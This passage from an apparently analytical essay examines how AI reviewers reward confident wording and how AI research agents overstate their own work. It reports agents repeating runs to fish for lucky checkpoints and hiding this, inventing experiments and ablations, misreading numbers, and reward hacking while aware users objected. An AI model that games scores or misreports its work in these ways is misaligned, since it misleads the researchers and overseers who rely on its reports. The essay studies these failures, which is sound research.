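| Qwen3 VL | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 3.7× |
| GLM-4.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 2.9× |

All six reviewers scored the cautious versions significantly below the originals. Only two, GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3, scored the confident versions significantly above the originals, by about a tenth of a point. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the confident versions significantly below.

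The rewrites are hard to compare with the originals because the rewriter also removed every reference to an appendix. Reviewers never saw the appendices, but they might still give an original credit for mentioning a proof in one, while the rewrite would seem to have no proof. The ordinary-tone versions are a fairer baseline because they went through the same process. Compared with them, confident wording raised scores by at most about 0.1 points, while cautious wording lowered scores by 0.1 to 0.8 points.

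The researchers also edited hedges and boosters separately, and gave the edited versions to three of the reviewers. Adding hedges to the confident versions, until they had 7.0 per 1,000 words, lowered the scores from all three. Removing most of the added boosters changed scores significantly only with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding boosters to the cautious versions lowered their scores even further, perhaps because a text full of both "clearly" and "may" sounds confused.

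Li and colleagues found a similar imbalance. Cautious claims of novelty lowered scores by 0.35 points, while assertive ones raised them by 0.19, and the imbalance was even larger for claims about scope. Evidence framing was the exception, since stressing the evidence raised scores about as much as playing it down lowered them.

Penalizing heavy hedging can be reasonable. Authors know things that their readers don't, such as how often a run failed before it worked, and an honest author with doubts will hedge. A reviewer who reads that a method "appears to" improve accuracy, next to a table in which accuracy plainly improves, may reasonably wonder whether something is wrong with the results. In these experiments, however, an AI model had added the hedges on request, so they carried no information about the authors' doubts. The reviewers could not have known that, and were applying a rule that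 may work for ordinary papers, much like a human reviewer who takes careful prose as a sign of careful research.

During training, a system can learn to drop its hedges whether or not they are justified. It is unclear how strongly training would push a system to do this, because both levels of added hedging were far above normal. In the experiment by Baumann and colleagues, the rewriters added about 52 hedging words per paper and removed 29, and scores still rose. The researchers used their own list of hedging words, so their counts are not comparable with those above, and other changes may have outweighed the effect of the hedges. Still, the result suggests that AI reviewers tolerate a moderate amount of caution.

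### Whether the rewrites kept the content

The three studies all intended their rewrites to preserve content, but they differ in how well they enforced this. Li and colleagues told the rewriters to keep the methods, reported values and findings. A program then checked that items such as citations, cross-references, figures and code were still present. It did not check whether sentences kept their meaning, and the rewriters could edit captions, tables and the interpretation of results.

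*Style over Substance?* includes more direct checks. The rewrites scored at least 0.99 out of 1 on two measures of similarity to the originals, and between 57% and 80% of the matched sentences were identical. These checks rule out wholesale changes but could easily miss a small, important one, such as a deleted "not".

A third measure, AlignScore, estimates whether two texts agree on the facts. Its score was lowest for the cautious versions, at 0.895, and rose to 0.935 when the researchers removed hedges and boosters from the comparison. They conclude that the measure is sensitive to such words. But "improves accuracy" and "may improve accuracy" are different claims, so it may be impossible to change how confident a paper sounds by much without changing its claims.

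The researchers illustrate their method with passages from their own paper, and the confident versions contain stronger claims than the originals. One original sentence states that papers in different styles "also differ" in content and quality, which the confident version changes to "invariably differ". This strengthens the claim without adding evidence, so it is overclaiming by the definition used here. In another passage, the statement that a rewrite "should preserve" the scientific content becomes a statement that it "preserves" the content, although the researchers still had to check this.

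A reviewer may have good reason to mark down a cautious paper because it claims less, but not to mark up a confident one that claims more on the same evidence. The confident versions scored almost the same as the ordinary-tone ones. If they had scored much higher, slips like "invariably" would have made the gap look worse for the reviewers.

The revisions in the study by Baumann and colleagues strayed furthest from the originals. The researchers inspected five papers, picked at random from those whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the edits concerned style, but one paper had gained invented experiments and accuracy figures, and another a new theorem without a proof. A reviewer who sees only the paper can't tell that an experiment never took place, and would be right to give extra credit for a real one. The higher score in that case was a response to fabricated evidence, which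 is a more serious problem than wording. Because the sample included only papers with large gains, it doesn't show how often this happened across all 60 papers or how much of the 0.45 points it explains.

A rewrite that keeps every fact can still make a paper clearer. Suppose a paper's introduction mentions only that the authors tested their method on five datasets, and the results appear in a table on page eight. A rewriter who wants to stress the evidence might add that accuracy rose on three datasets but not on the other two. A hurried reader would then learn more, and a higher score might be more accurate. If the rewriter instead added only that accuracy rose by up to 12 points, that would be selective framing. The average gain of 0.29 points for evidence framing could include both kinds of edit, and the score does not distinguish them.

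### When low scores rise and high scores fall

In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a paper's first AI score strongly predicted how rewriting would change that score. Under the standard prompt, rewriting to stress the evidence raised scores by an average of 1.05 points for papers that first scored between 1 and 3, and lowered them by an average of 0.19 for papers that first scored between 8 and 10. This pattern alone does not show that rhetoric helps weak papers and hurts strong ones.

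Chance could produce the same pattern. Suppose a reviewer's scores for a certain kind of paper vary at random, with a 4 a quarter of the time, a 6 half of the time and an 8 a quarter of the time. The average is 6. If researchers resubmit the papers that got a 4 without changing a word, the scores will rise by 2 points on average, and if they resubmit the papers that got an 8, the scores will fall by 2 points on average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The limits of the scale add to the pattern, because a paper with a very high score has little room to rise.

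Li and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and their data suggest that these matter a lot. The reviewer Qwen 3.5 Flash, for instance, responded as follows when GPT-5.5 changed the novelty claims:

| Original score | Assertive version | Cautious version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 (45 papers) | +0.84 | +0.24 | 0.60 |
| 8–10 (62 papers) | −0.39 | −1.03 | 0.65 |

Scores rose in the lower group even for the cautious versions and fell in the upper group even for the assertive versions, but the difference between the two versions was nearly the same in both groups. Both changes are measured from the same original score, so any luck in that score cancels out when one change is subtracted from the other. The results therefore still support an effect of wording, but not the claim that low-scoring papers benefit most.

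Human ratings offer another check because they don't share the random error in the AI reviewer's first scores. Li and colleagues also had the rewriters make all six positive changes at once. When papers were grouped by the AI reviewer's first score, the average change ran from +1.42 points for the lowest group to −0.88 for the highest. Most of this apparent pattern disappeared when papers were grouped by human rating, where the average change ran only from +0.28 for the lowest group to +0.10 for papers rated 6 to 7.

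### Strong and weak papers

The difference test asks whether a change of presentation helps strong work more than weak work, as clearer writing should. Two of the studies have the data for a rough version of it. *Style over Substance?* reports how often each version won among accepted and rejected papers. Subtracting the cautious version's wins from the confident version's gives a net preference in percentage points, and D is the preference for accepted papers minus the preference for rejected ones:

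| Reviewer | Accepted papers | Rejected papers | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 14 | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38 | 32 | +6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13 | 5 | +8 |
| Gemma 3 | 40 | 46 | −6 |
| Qwen3 VL | 21 | 32 | −11 |
| GLM-4.7 | 39 | 33 | +6 |

In both groups, the reviewers prefer confident wording by an average of 27 points, so D is almost exactly zero. We would expect this if they were responding to tone regardless of the evidence behind it. If they had used the wording to understand the papers better, replacing heavy hedges with confident statements should have helped the accepted papers more.

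When Li and colleagues made all the changes at once, papers that people had rated 6 to 7 gained 0.10 points and those rated lowest gained 0.28, so D is −0.18. With about 40 papers in each group and no reported margin of error for the difference, this could easily be chance. When they made one change at a time, they found no consistent tendency for the effects to grow or shrink as human ratings rose.

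So the rewrites do not pass the difference test, but there are two reasons not to make too much of this. One is that human ratings and acceptance decisions are poor measures of quality. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.18 between pairs of human reviewers' scores at ICLR 2026. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings with correlation r:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

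The conference had about four reviews per paper, so the reliability of a paper's average rating is 4 × 0.18 / (1 + 3 × 0.18), or 0.47. A paper rated two points above the average would be about one point better in the qualities that reviewers agree on. The "strong" and "weak" groups differ less in those qualities than in their ratings, which brings D closer to zero.

Caution is also needed because clear writing can widen the gap between strong and weak papers only if the reader can recognize a flaw when it is easy to see. *Style over Substance?* cites experiments by Dycke and Gurevych in which AI reviewers did not reliably identify faulty reasoning. With such a reviewer, D might be near zero even for an honest clarification.

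### Scores without a test of understanding

None of the three studies measured whether readers understood the rewritten papers better. They recorded scores and the text of AI reviews, but included no factual questions, for AI reviewers or people, about what the papers had found. They therefore did not test the most innocent explanation for the higher scores, which is that the rewritten papers were easier to understand.

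*Style over Substance?* has some indirect evidence against that explanation. Another AI model counted the reviews' positive and negative remarks about each aspect of a paper. Reviewers made more favorable remarks about the presentation of confident papers than of cautious ones, but the size of this shift was almost unrelated to the change in score (correlation 0.04). If reviewers had preferred the confident versions because they were easier to follow, the two should have been correlated. Still, praise for presentation is a poor substitute for a comprehension test, especially since readers' feeling of clarity can mislead them.

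In a better experiment, researchers would question the reviewer about each version in a separate session. They could ask how many comparisons favored the new method, how large the improvements were, and which settings the authors had not tested. If stressing the evidence raised both the score and the share of correct answers, the rewrite would be clearer, at least to that reviewer. If the score rose while the answers stayed the same, better understanding of those facts could not explain the increase. If the answers became less accurate, the rewrite would have misled the reviewer, whatever happened to the score.

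Even this experiment could compare the answers only with what the papers report, because the researchers used other people's real submissions and did not have the full experimental records. The results also don't show how an AI reviewer would score version P of the invented example, which leaves out two failures. In the two larger studies, the rewriters were told to keep the reported findings, so version P would have broken the rules. Baumann and colleagues had no such general rule, though they told the rewriters to keep every figure and table. They did not measure the effect of omissions separately.

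## How far AI agents overstate their own research

Someone who sees only a paper can't tell whether its experiments took place. The people who run an AI research agent can, because they also have its logs, code and result files. Several groups have now compared agents' papers with these records, and the mismatches they found fall into four kinds. If an agent's method helped on three of five datasets, as in the invented example, they might look like this:

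| Kind | What the agent writes | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | "It also helped on a sixth dataset." | There was no sixth test |
| Misreading | "It helped on four of five datasets." | The agent copied one figure from the wrong run |
| Overclaiming | "It improves accuracy on any dataset." | Five tests could not show this, and two of them contradict it |
| Omission | "It improved accuracy on three datasets." | The paper leaves out the two failures |

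Misreading also includes giving a real result an explanation that the data contradict. Omission is the kind of selective framing used in version P.

### Reruns that looked like progress

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes early results from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether agents can invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to beat a strong existing method for further training a language model. The researchers compared each agent's gain with that of the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The first two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper.

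On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method slowed training a lot, and the figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared scores at similar training times and excluded improvements outside the task's scope. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

The write-ups gave a better impression. When the two agents struggled to make progress, they both repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a lucky score look like an improvement. Suppose a method has no effect, and its score varies randomly from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. A single run would match the baseline on average, but the best of five would beat it by about 1.2 points on average, and the best of ten by about 1.5. Readers can allow for this only if they know how many runs there were.

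The agents' transcripts show that both recognized this problem and went ahead anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly and only for some measures, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups explained the new mechanisms at length, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both.

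Epoch AI later tested two newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and neither fully solved the task. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It had searched the starting code for the term "SDPO", yet it did not mention SDPO or any precedent for its method. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. The change it then presented as its main novelty contributed little to its score.

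### Two failed projects, reported fairly

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found much more honest reporting. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each. The original papers' authors graded the results and firmly rejected both.

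Before the experiment, seven of eleven collaborators expected the agent to cherry-pick its results or try analyses until one looked significant, and four expected it to misreport whether an experiment had succeeded. The researchers read the raw logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to support a more attractive conclusion. Both agents started with marketable claims and dropped them when the experiments failed. One briefly seemed to have a result that reversed its negative finding, but it checked the statistics and found an error. The agents' subagents invented or misreported results five times. The main agents had instructions to double-check this work and caught all five cases before the final draft.

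The papers still had faults of presentation. One agent tested a few ways to use a model's internals to detect a shift in data and, when they failed, concluded that no internal signal would work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, called this "a huge leap". Overstating a negative result like this could lead readers to abandon a promising line of research. David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, found it "dense and heavily hedged", which often made it hard to see what the agent had done. The agents had responded to AI reviewers' objections by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which made the papers more cautious but harder to read, much like version U of the invented example.

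Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had left its reruns out of its InnovationEval write-up. This time the model registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding. The tasks may explain the difference, because the goal in InnovationEval was a higher score, while Kirgis and colleagues asked a question that could be answered "no". However, the two tests also used different software and instructions, and the repeated project was a single run.

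### How many papers fail a check against the logs

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count. Ten scientists proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. Nine agents attempted all 15, and GPT-6 Astra checked each finished paper against its code and logs. Of the 135 papers, 114 (84%) failed this integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the logs.

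Of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers, 11 passed, compared with 6 of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 4 of Claude Opus 5.5's. None of the papers by the other six agents passed, including those by Opus 4.8, so its honest reporting in the study by Kirgis and colleagues doesn't mean that its papers are generally reliable.

The check is strict because each paper must meet all of its roughly 18 integrity criteria. An agent that met each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 40% of the time (0.95¹⁸). But occasional slips can't explain most of the failures. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), which re-analyses the same papers, reports that the six agents without a single pass met only 54% to 67% of the criteria on average.

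The failure rate also depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had. If that ratio held for all 135, about 69% would still fail. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's agents and the open-weight agents in the same order, which is somewhat reassuring because GPT-6 Astra had graded its own papers as well as the others.

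Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that papers almost never failed the criteria designed to catch outright cheating, such as writing results directly into the code or leaking test data. The researchers also hand-labeled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. The rest had no source in the files, though an agent might have computed a number without saving it.

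In one paper, for example, the agent reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder (a part of a model that processes its input). That number appears 24 times in the agent's files, but the closest match is a setting rather than a result. Someone who searched the files would find the number and might wrongly conclude the claim was sound.

Wrong numbers therefore come from misreading much more often than from fabrication. This is consistent with the finding that many papers claim work that never happened, because an agent can claim to have run a check without giving a figure for it. Better records may reduce both problems. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports mismatched or unverifiable claims at rates of only 3.6% to 16.7% for a system that links its claims to evidence.

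### Experiments that never took place

The clearest cases of fabrication come from developers who checked their own agent's papers. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a published paper and its code, looks for an improvement and writes a new paper about it. Its coding agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model that is now old. The developers generated six papers from each of three starting papers, picked the best from each set, and checked those three against the code and results.

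At least two of the three papers described extra experiments that the agent had not run, even though its instructions prohibited this. The invented experiments tended to appear in side analyses and in ablation studies, which test how much part of a method matters by removing or changing it. They are easier to miss there than in the main results. Some papers also reported findings that their figures did not show, which is a form of misreading. One described an optional step in the code that the agent had not used.

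During development, when an AI reviewer complained that a draft had too few ablation studies, the writing agent often made some up, and the review score rose. Explicitly telling the agent not to invent data was not enough to prevent this. Giving it a well-organized summary of the experiments it had run helped more, but did not eliminate the fabrication.

A high score therefore did not guarantee accuracy. For one starting paper, the researchers chose a draft that scored 6 over drafts that scored 6.25 and 6.50 because they judged it higher quality. The higher-scoring drafts turned out to contain more false numbers and claims. A developer who kept the highest-scoring draft would have ended up with a less accurate paper, even without training the model.

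*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, cites a study called EviBound in which an agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks without a verified result on any of them. Claims matched verified results only after the researchers built verification into the system.

### Correct results with the wrong explanation

An agent can also run an experiment and report the numbers correctly but misunderstand them. In *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) asked agents to find a way to distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons, using a simulated light detector in ice. The agents could measure when each photon (particle of light) arrived.

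Three of the five agents given an open-ended prompt defended a physically incorrect explanation. Each had calculated the share of photons that arrived in the first 20% to 25% of an event's duration. At 10 meters, this share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, and the agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper burst of early light. But in the same data, 17% of the electrons' photons arrived within one nanosecond of the first, compared with 37% of the muons' photons.

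The measure was misleading because it depended on when the last photon arrived. Suppose nearly all the photons in an event arrive within 20 nanoseconds. If the last one arrives at 20 nanoseconds, the first quarter of the event lasts 5 nanoseconds and may contain only some of them. If one late photon arrives at 100 nanoseconds, the first quarter lasts 25 nanoseconds and contains almost all of them. At 10 meters, electron events had about eight times as many photons as muon events, so they were more likely to include a late one. At 25 meters, where both kinds of event had about four photons, the difference disappeared.

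Eulig found correct-looking results with wrong explanations in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 3 of 8 runs with two Gemini 2.5 models. He classified the runs by himself and claims only that the failure exists, not how often it occurs. The agents did not ignore evidence in general, since all five that were given background information with a false claim about the particles tested the claim and rejected it. One of the five then defended its choice of measure by claiming that muon arrival times spread over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own results gave 6.73 nanoseconds.

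Some of these agents also claimed that a pattern was general when their own data showed that it failed at another distance. Language models make a similar mistake when they describe other people's research. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts and found that the models tended to leave out details that limited the conclusions. For instance, a finding that a drug helped the 40 students in a trial might become a statement that the drug helps.

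In a direct comparison, the odds that a summary contained a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high for AI summaries as for human-written ones (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The study describes this as nearly five times more likely, which slightly overstates the difference. If 30% of the human-written summaries contained a broad generalization, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 68% of the AI summaries did, or a little over twice as many. Newer models tended to do worse than earlier ones, but all the models named in the abstract, including ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now well out of date.

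### Imitation, approval or error

AI agents may overstate their research partly because they imitate the published papers they learn from. Human authors oversell too, as the spin in medical abstracts shows, and *Autonomous Research Agents* warns that agents working without oversight may inherit and amplify this habit. Papers also have conventional parts, such as an ablation study and an explanation of why the method works, and a model that has learned to include them may invent the content when it has none. The inventions that Miyai and colleagues found fit this explanation, as do the made-up results that Tong and colleagues' idea generator was already producing before any citation training.

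Training toward approval may also cause overstatement, because a rater who can't see the logs may prefer a success story. In the work by Miyai and colleagues, invented ablations raised the review score, which shows how such training could teach a model to fabricate. But they weren't training the agent on that score. It had received a comment asking for ablations, and a request in a prompt can lead a model to fabricate without any reward.

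Many of the wrong numbers are probably simple mistakes. An agent may produce thousands of results with similar labels, and it can copy one from the wrong run by accident. Miyai and colleagues greatly reduced copying mistakes by converting the ablation results into tables automatically. That change would probably not have helped so much if the agent had been trying to mislead anyone.

The agents had recognized that the InnovationEval reruns would inflate their scores, so error does not explain the reruns. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, but say it is unclear how far it reflects deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. The agents were also told to beat a baseline, which could have encouraged them to inflate their scores whatever their training had rewarded. Overstatement alone therefore doesn't show that a reward caused it.

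To tell the causes apart, researchers could look for the different patterns that each would tend to produce:

| Comparison | Imitation | Training toward approval | Plain error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the mistakes | Mostly flattering | Mostly flattering | Both ways |
| Conference paper or internal log, from the same results | Paper overstates more | Depends on what raters rewarded | Similar |
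| More training on approval | Little change | More overstatement | Little change |
| Better-organized records | Some improvement | Little change | Large improvement |

Whether the mistakes tend to favor the agent's method would be the easiest thing to check. Suppose an auditor finds 20 wrong numbers in an agent's papers, and 16 of them make its method look better than it is. If mistakes were equally likely to go either way, the chance of finding at least 16 that favored the method would be about 0.6%. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled where each number came from but not whether it favored the method, so someone would have to go through the claims again.

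Even if most of an agent's errors make its results look better, they could still be honest mistakes. An agent that investigates disappointing numbers but accepts good ones will correct more of the errors that hurt its results and leave in those that help. Researchers could test for this by planting errors of both kinds in the result files and recording which ones the agent catches.

In *Into the Unknown*, the agents knew that every number had to match a log entry, and most still failed. An agent skillfully seeking this judge's approval would have made its numbers match, so some of the failures look more like error or habit. Training could still have created that habit by rewarding overstatement in earlier tasks where nobody checked.

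A training experiment would give stronger evidence. Researchers could make three copies of one model. They would reward the first for approval from a judge that sees only the paper, reward the second for agreement with the experimental record, and leave the third unchanged. All three would then write up the same new experiments, including some clear failures. If the first copy overstated its results more than the unchanged one, the approval reward would have caused the increase. If the unchanged copy overstated them just as much, the cause would lie in the model's earlier training or in ordinary mistakes. Repeating the test on versions saved before and after the model's original reinforcement learning would help separate overstatement learned by imitation from overstatement learned through earlier rewards for approval.

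## Whether presentation gains count as reward hacking

Even if researchers showed that a reward for approval had changed how an agent writes, whether the change was reward hacking would depend on what the designers wanted. An agent could gain reward without running another experiment by switching from version U of the invented paper to version C, or from version C to version P. Computer scientists have proposed several exact definitions of reward hacking and gaming, which do not always agree on whether these two changes qualify.

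### Proxies that reverse the right order

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare how a proxy and the true reward rank policies. A policy is a rule for what an agent does, such as "always write version P". A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the total reward a policy earns on average. Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

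Their example is a robot that cleans a house. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each. Rewarding the robot only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic earns one point and cleaning the other two rooms earns none, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If the robot follows a fixed plan, rewarding it one point each for the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because the worse of two plans never earns more than the better one.

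This safety is lost if the robot can act at random. The reward for the attic and bedroom then ranks a robot that cleans the attic one day in ten and otherwise does nothing (0.1 points a day) above one that cleans the kitchen every day (0 points). Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent can choose among all such random policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

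For the invented paper, suppose citations are the proxy and the accuracy of readers' beliefs is the true reward. Readers with no initial view put the method's chance of success at 0.50 after reading version U, 0.57 after version C and 0.80 after version P, while the full record supports 0.57. If citations rise with readers' confidence, moving from U to C increases both citations and accuracy. Moving from C to P increases citations but makes readers' beliefs less accurate, so citations are a hackable proxy.

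A hackable reward is flawed, but the flaw doesn't prove that anyone has exploited it. Suppose the true reward is how well a method works. If a method helped on all five datasets but its paper described it obscurely, readers would stay at 0.50, below the 0.57 for version C. The proxy would then rank the worse method higher, although neither paper misled anyone. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking, and that their definition is arguably too strict.

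*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking by the result of training. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the behavior of a starting system, and optimizing the proxy must leave the true reward lower than it was for that system. If the starting system writes like version U, an agent that learns to write like version P has hacked its reward, because readers' error rises from 0.07 to 0.23, while an agent that learns to write like version C has not.

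The result can differ for other readers. For skeptical readers who start at 0.25, the error is 0.19 after version U and 0.13 after version P. Version P would not count as hacking for these readers, even though version C would have left them with no error. Under this definition, if the original version is written badly enough, a later version can use a lot of persuasive packaging without counting as hacking.

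### Changes that raise only the score

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) distinguishes improvement from gaming by cause and effect. In its example, a company screens software engineers with a classifier that gives credit for contributions to open-source projects. Some applicants polish their résumés, while others contribute more code. A response counts as improvement if it raises the target, here engineering skill, and as gaming if it changes only the classifier's prediction.

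Contributing code counts as improvement if writing it builds skill. But if skilled engineers are simply more likely to contribute, an applicant who contributes more will get a better result from the classifier without becoming a better engineer.

To evaluate a whole scoring rule, Miller and colleagues calculate

improvement = (average target after people respond to the rule) − (average target before)

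The rule encourages improvement if the result is positive, and gaming if it is zero or negative. The formal definition of gaming therefore includes responses that harm the target as well as those that leave it unchanged.

Applied to the invented paper, the same two changes get different labels depending on the target:

| What the designers want | From U to C | From C to P |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Improvement | Improvement |
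| Readers' accurate understanding | Improvement | Gaming |
| A true finding | Gaming | Gaming |

If the target is citations, nothing that raises them counts as reward hacking. Tong and colleagues come close to this position by defining impact as expected citations, but their generator could still game the judge model. For example, an abstract with made-up results might win the judge's comparisons but get few citations because nobody could use the results.

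If the target is a true finding, even version C adds nothing, since wording cannot change whether the method works. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, though, these versions alone would not make the proxy hackable, because all three have the same true reward and a tie is not a reversal. Similarly, hype like the word "groundbreaking" that raises a score and misleads nobody is gaming in the causal sense, but it involves no reversal.

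"Gaming" also sounds needlessly accusatory. Miller and colleagues note that the label usually reflects the point of view of whoever runs the system, and that people can legitimately try to influence decisions about themselves. A scientist does nothing wrong by rewriting a hard-to-follow paper for a reviewer who cares only about truth.

Miller and colleagues also prove that designing a rule that encourages improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause the target to change. This suggests that a developer cannot learn from citation counts alone which kinds of wording to reward. Papers with more promotional words tend to get more citations, but this could be true whether or not those words help anyone understand the paper.

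### The argument that every presentation gain is hacking

Most designers probably want something broader than any single row of the table, such as research that is true, useful and understood. With that target, someone might argue that every gain from presentation is reward hacking:

1. Designers want valuable research.
2. Citations are only a proxy for that value.
3. Changes of presentation can raise citations.
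4. They do so without raising the value of the research.

The first two premises are reasonable. The third is plausible, although the evidence for it is still indirect.

The fourth premise is false for clarity. Suppose a method would save a lab 100 hours if it works on the lab's data. Trying it takes lab A 52 hours and lab B 70 hours, because B's data need more preparation. Each lab tries the method and cites the paper if it expects to save more time than it spends. The full record supports a 57% chance of success, so on average lab A would gain about 5 hours from a trial and lab B would lose about 13.

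| Version both labs read | Chance they expect | Who tries the method | Citations | Average hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 50% | Neither | 0 | 0 |
| C | 57% | Lab A | 1 | 5 |
| P | 80% | Both | 2 | −8 |

Citations rise at both steps, but the paper's value rises with version C and falls with version P. Version C gains citations because its clarity helps the right lab use the result, while version P gains more by persuading lab B to waste its time. The argument therefore works only for persuasive packaging. In that case the fourth premise may be too mild, because packaging can lower the value of research, not just fail to raise it.

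Misleading write-ups can also convince AI agents. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that agents often cheat on very difficult tasks without making this clear in their output. Agents that later work on the same project typically don't flag the cheating, probably in part because the write-ups have convinced them.

Researchers already use "reward hacking" for some exploits that involve style. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes reward models that learn to reward text style or answer length, which are only correlated with what people want. Ornate vocabulary fits this description if it has no effect on what readers learn, but clear wording doesn't, because it helps readers directly.

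Human authors also oversell their work, and the definitions of reward hacking apply to people too, so using the term for AI systems that do the same is not a double standard. Skalse and colleagues give universities that reject their most qualified applicants to look more selective as one example of optimizing a proxy with unintended results. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2019) lists the visibility of academic papers among the areas where people worry about gaming.

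If human-written papers are the baseline in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, an AI system that oversells about as much as people do has not hacked its reward. That might be a sensible standard for deciding whether the system is worse than a human author, but it is a poor one for deciding whether the reward encourages honest writing, because human authors also have reasons to oversell.

A more serious objection is that uptake is itself valuable, because research has to be read to be useful. A system that attracts more readers has therefore arguably done something its designers wanted. This is partly true, and it is why clarity has value. But attention is useful mainly as a means to other things, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly a system can behave if its reward treats a means as an end.

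Their abstract example could describe a lab that spends 50 weeks on experiments, which earn no points until someone uses the results. The lab then spends a week promoting its paper, which loses it 1 point, and the following week other people use the result, which earns it 20 points. Over the 52-week cycle, the lab averages (20 − 1) / 52, or 0.37 points a week.

Suppose the designers add 1 point for each week of promotion instead of deducting it, because they know that promotion leads to use. The full cycle then earns (20 + 1) / 52, or 0.40 points a week, but promoting the same paper every week earns 1. An agent that maximized this reward would never return to its experiments, and its true average would be −1 point a week.

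Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their example, even slightly confusing means with ends leads to the worst possible result if the end is valuable enough and takes long enough to reach. The theorem covers only that example, and real readers would eventually tire of hearing about the same paper. The idea generators trained on citations are closer to the example, however, because they can earn a reward for one proposal after another without anyone carrying out the research.

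Designers choose the reward in every case of reward hacking, so the objection that they cannot complain when a system maximizes it does not show that presentation gains are something else. It is a good reason to blame the designers. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term, a closely related idea, as behavior that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. One of its examples is a student who copies homework to get a good mark. The teacher chose to reward good marks but wanted the student to learn.

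Some people might reserve the word "hacking" for systems that know they are cheating, and recent models do sometimes seem to know. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI evaluation organization METR, describes systems that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code despite showing awareness that users did not want this. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes many of this year's cases as looking "deliberate and premeditated". It also reprints some of METR's results, in which the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

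But none of the definitions above requires intent. Skalse and colleagues' examples include an electronic circuit, produced by automated variation and selection, that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. The circuit had no intentions. A system that learns to omit failed experiments because papers without them score well could also mislead readers without planning to. Intent still matters for safety, because a system that knows its paper is misleading may also try to hide the evidence.

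### Whether automatic rewriting improves papers

The same disagreement arises in research on AI reviewers. Baumann and colleagues use the term "paper laundering" for fully automatic rewrites that raise review scores without improving the science. They agree that AI can correct a manuscript's grammar and make it more readable, but they give several reasons for rejecting the objection that paper laundering is harmless because it makes papers better.

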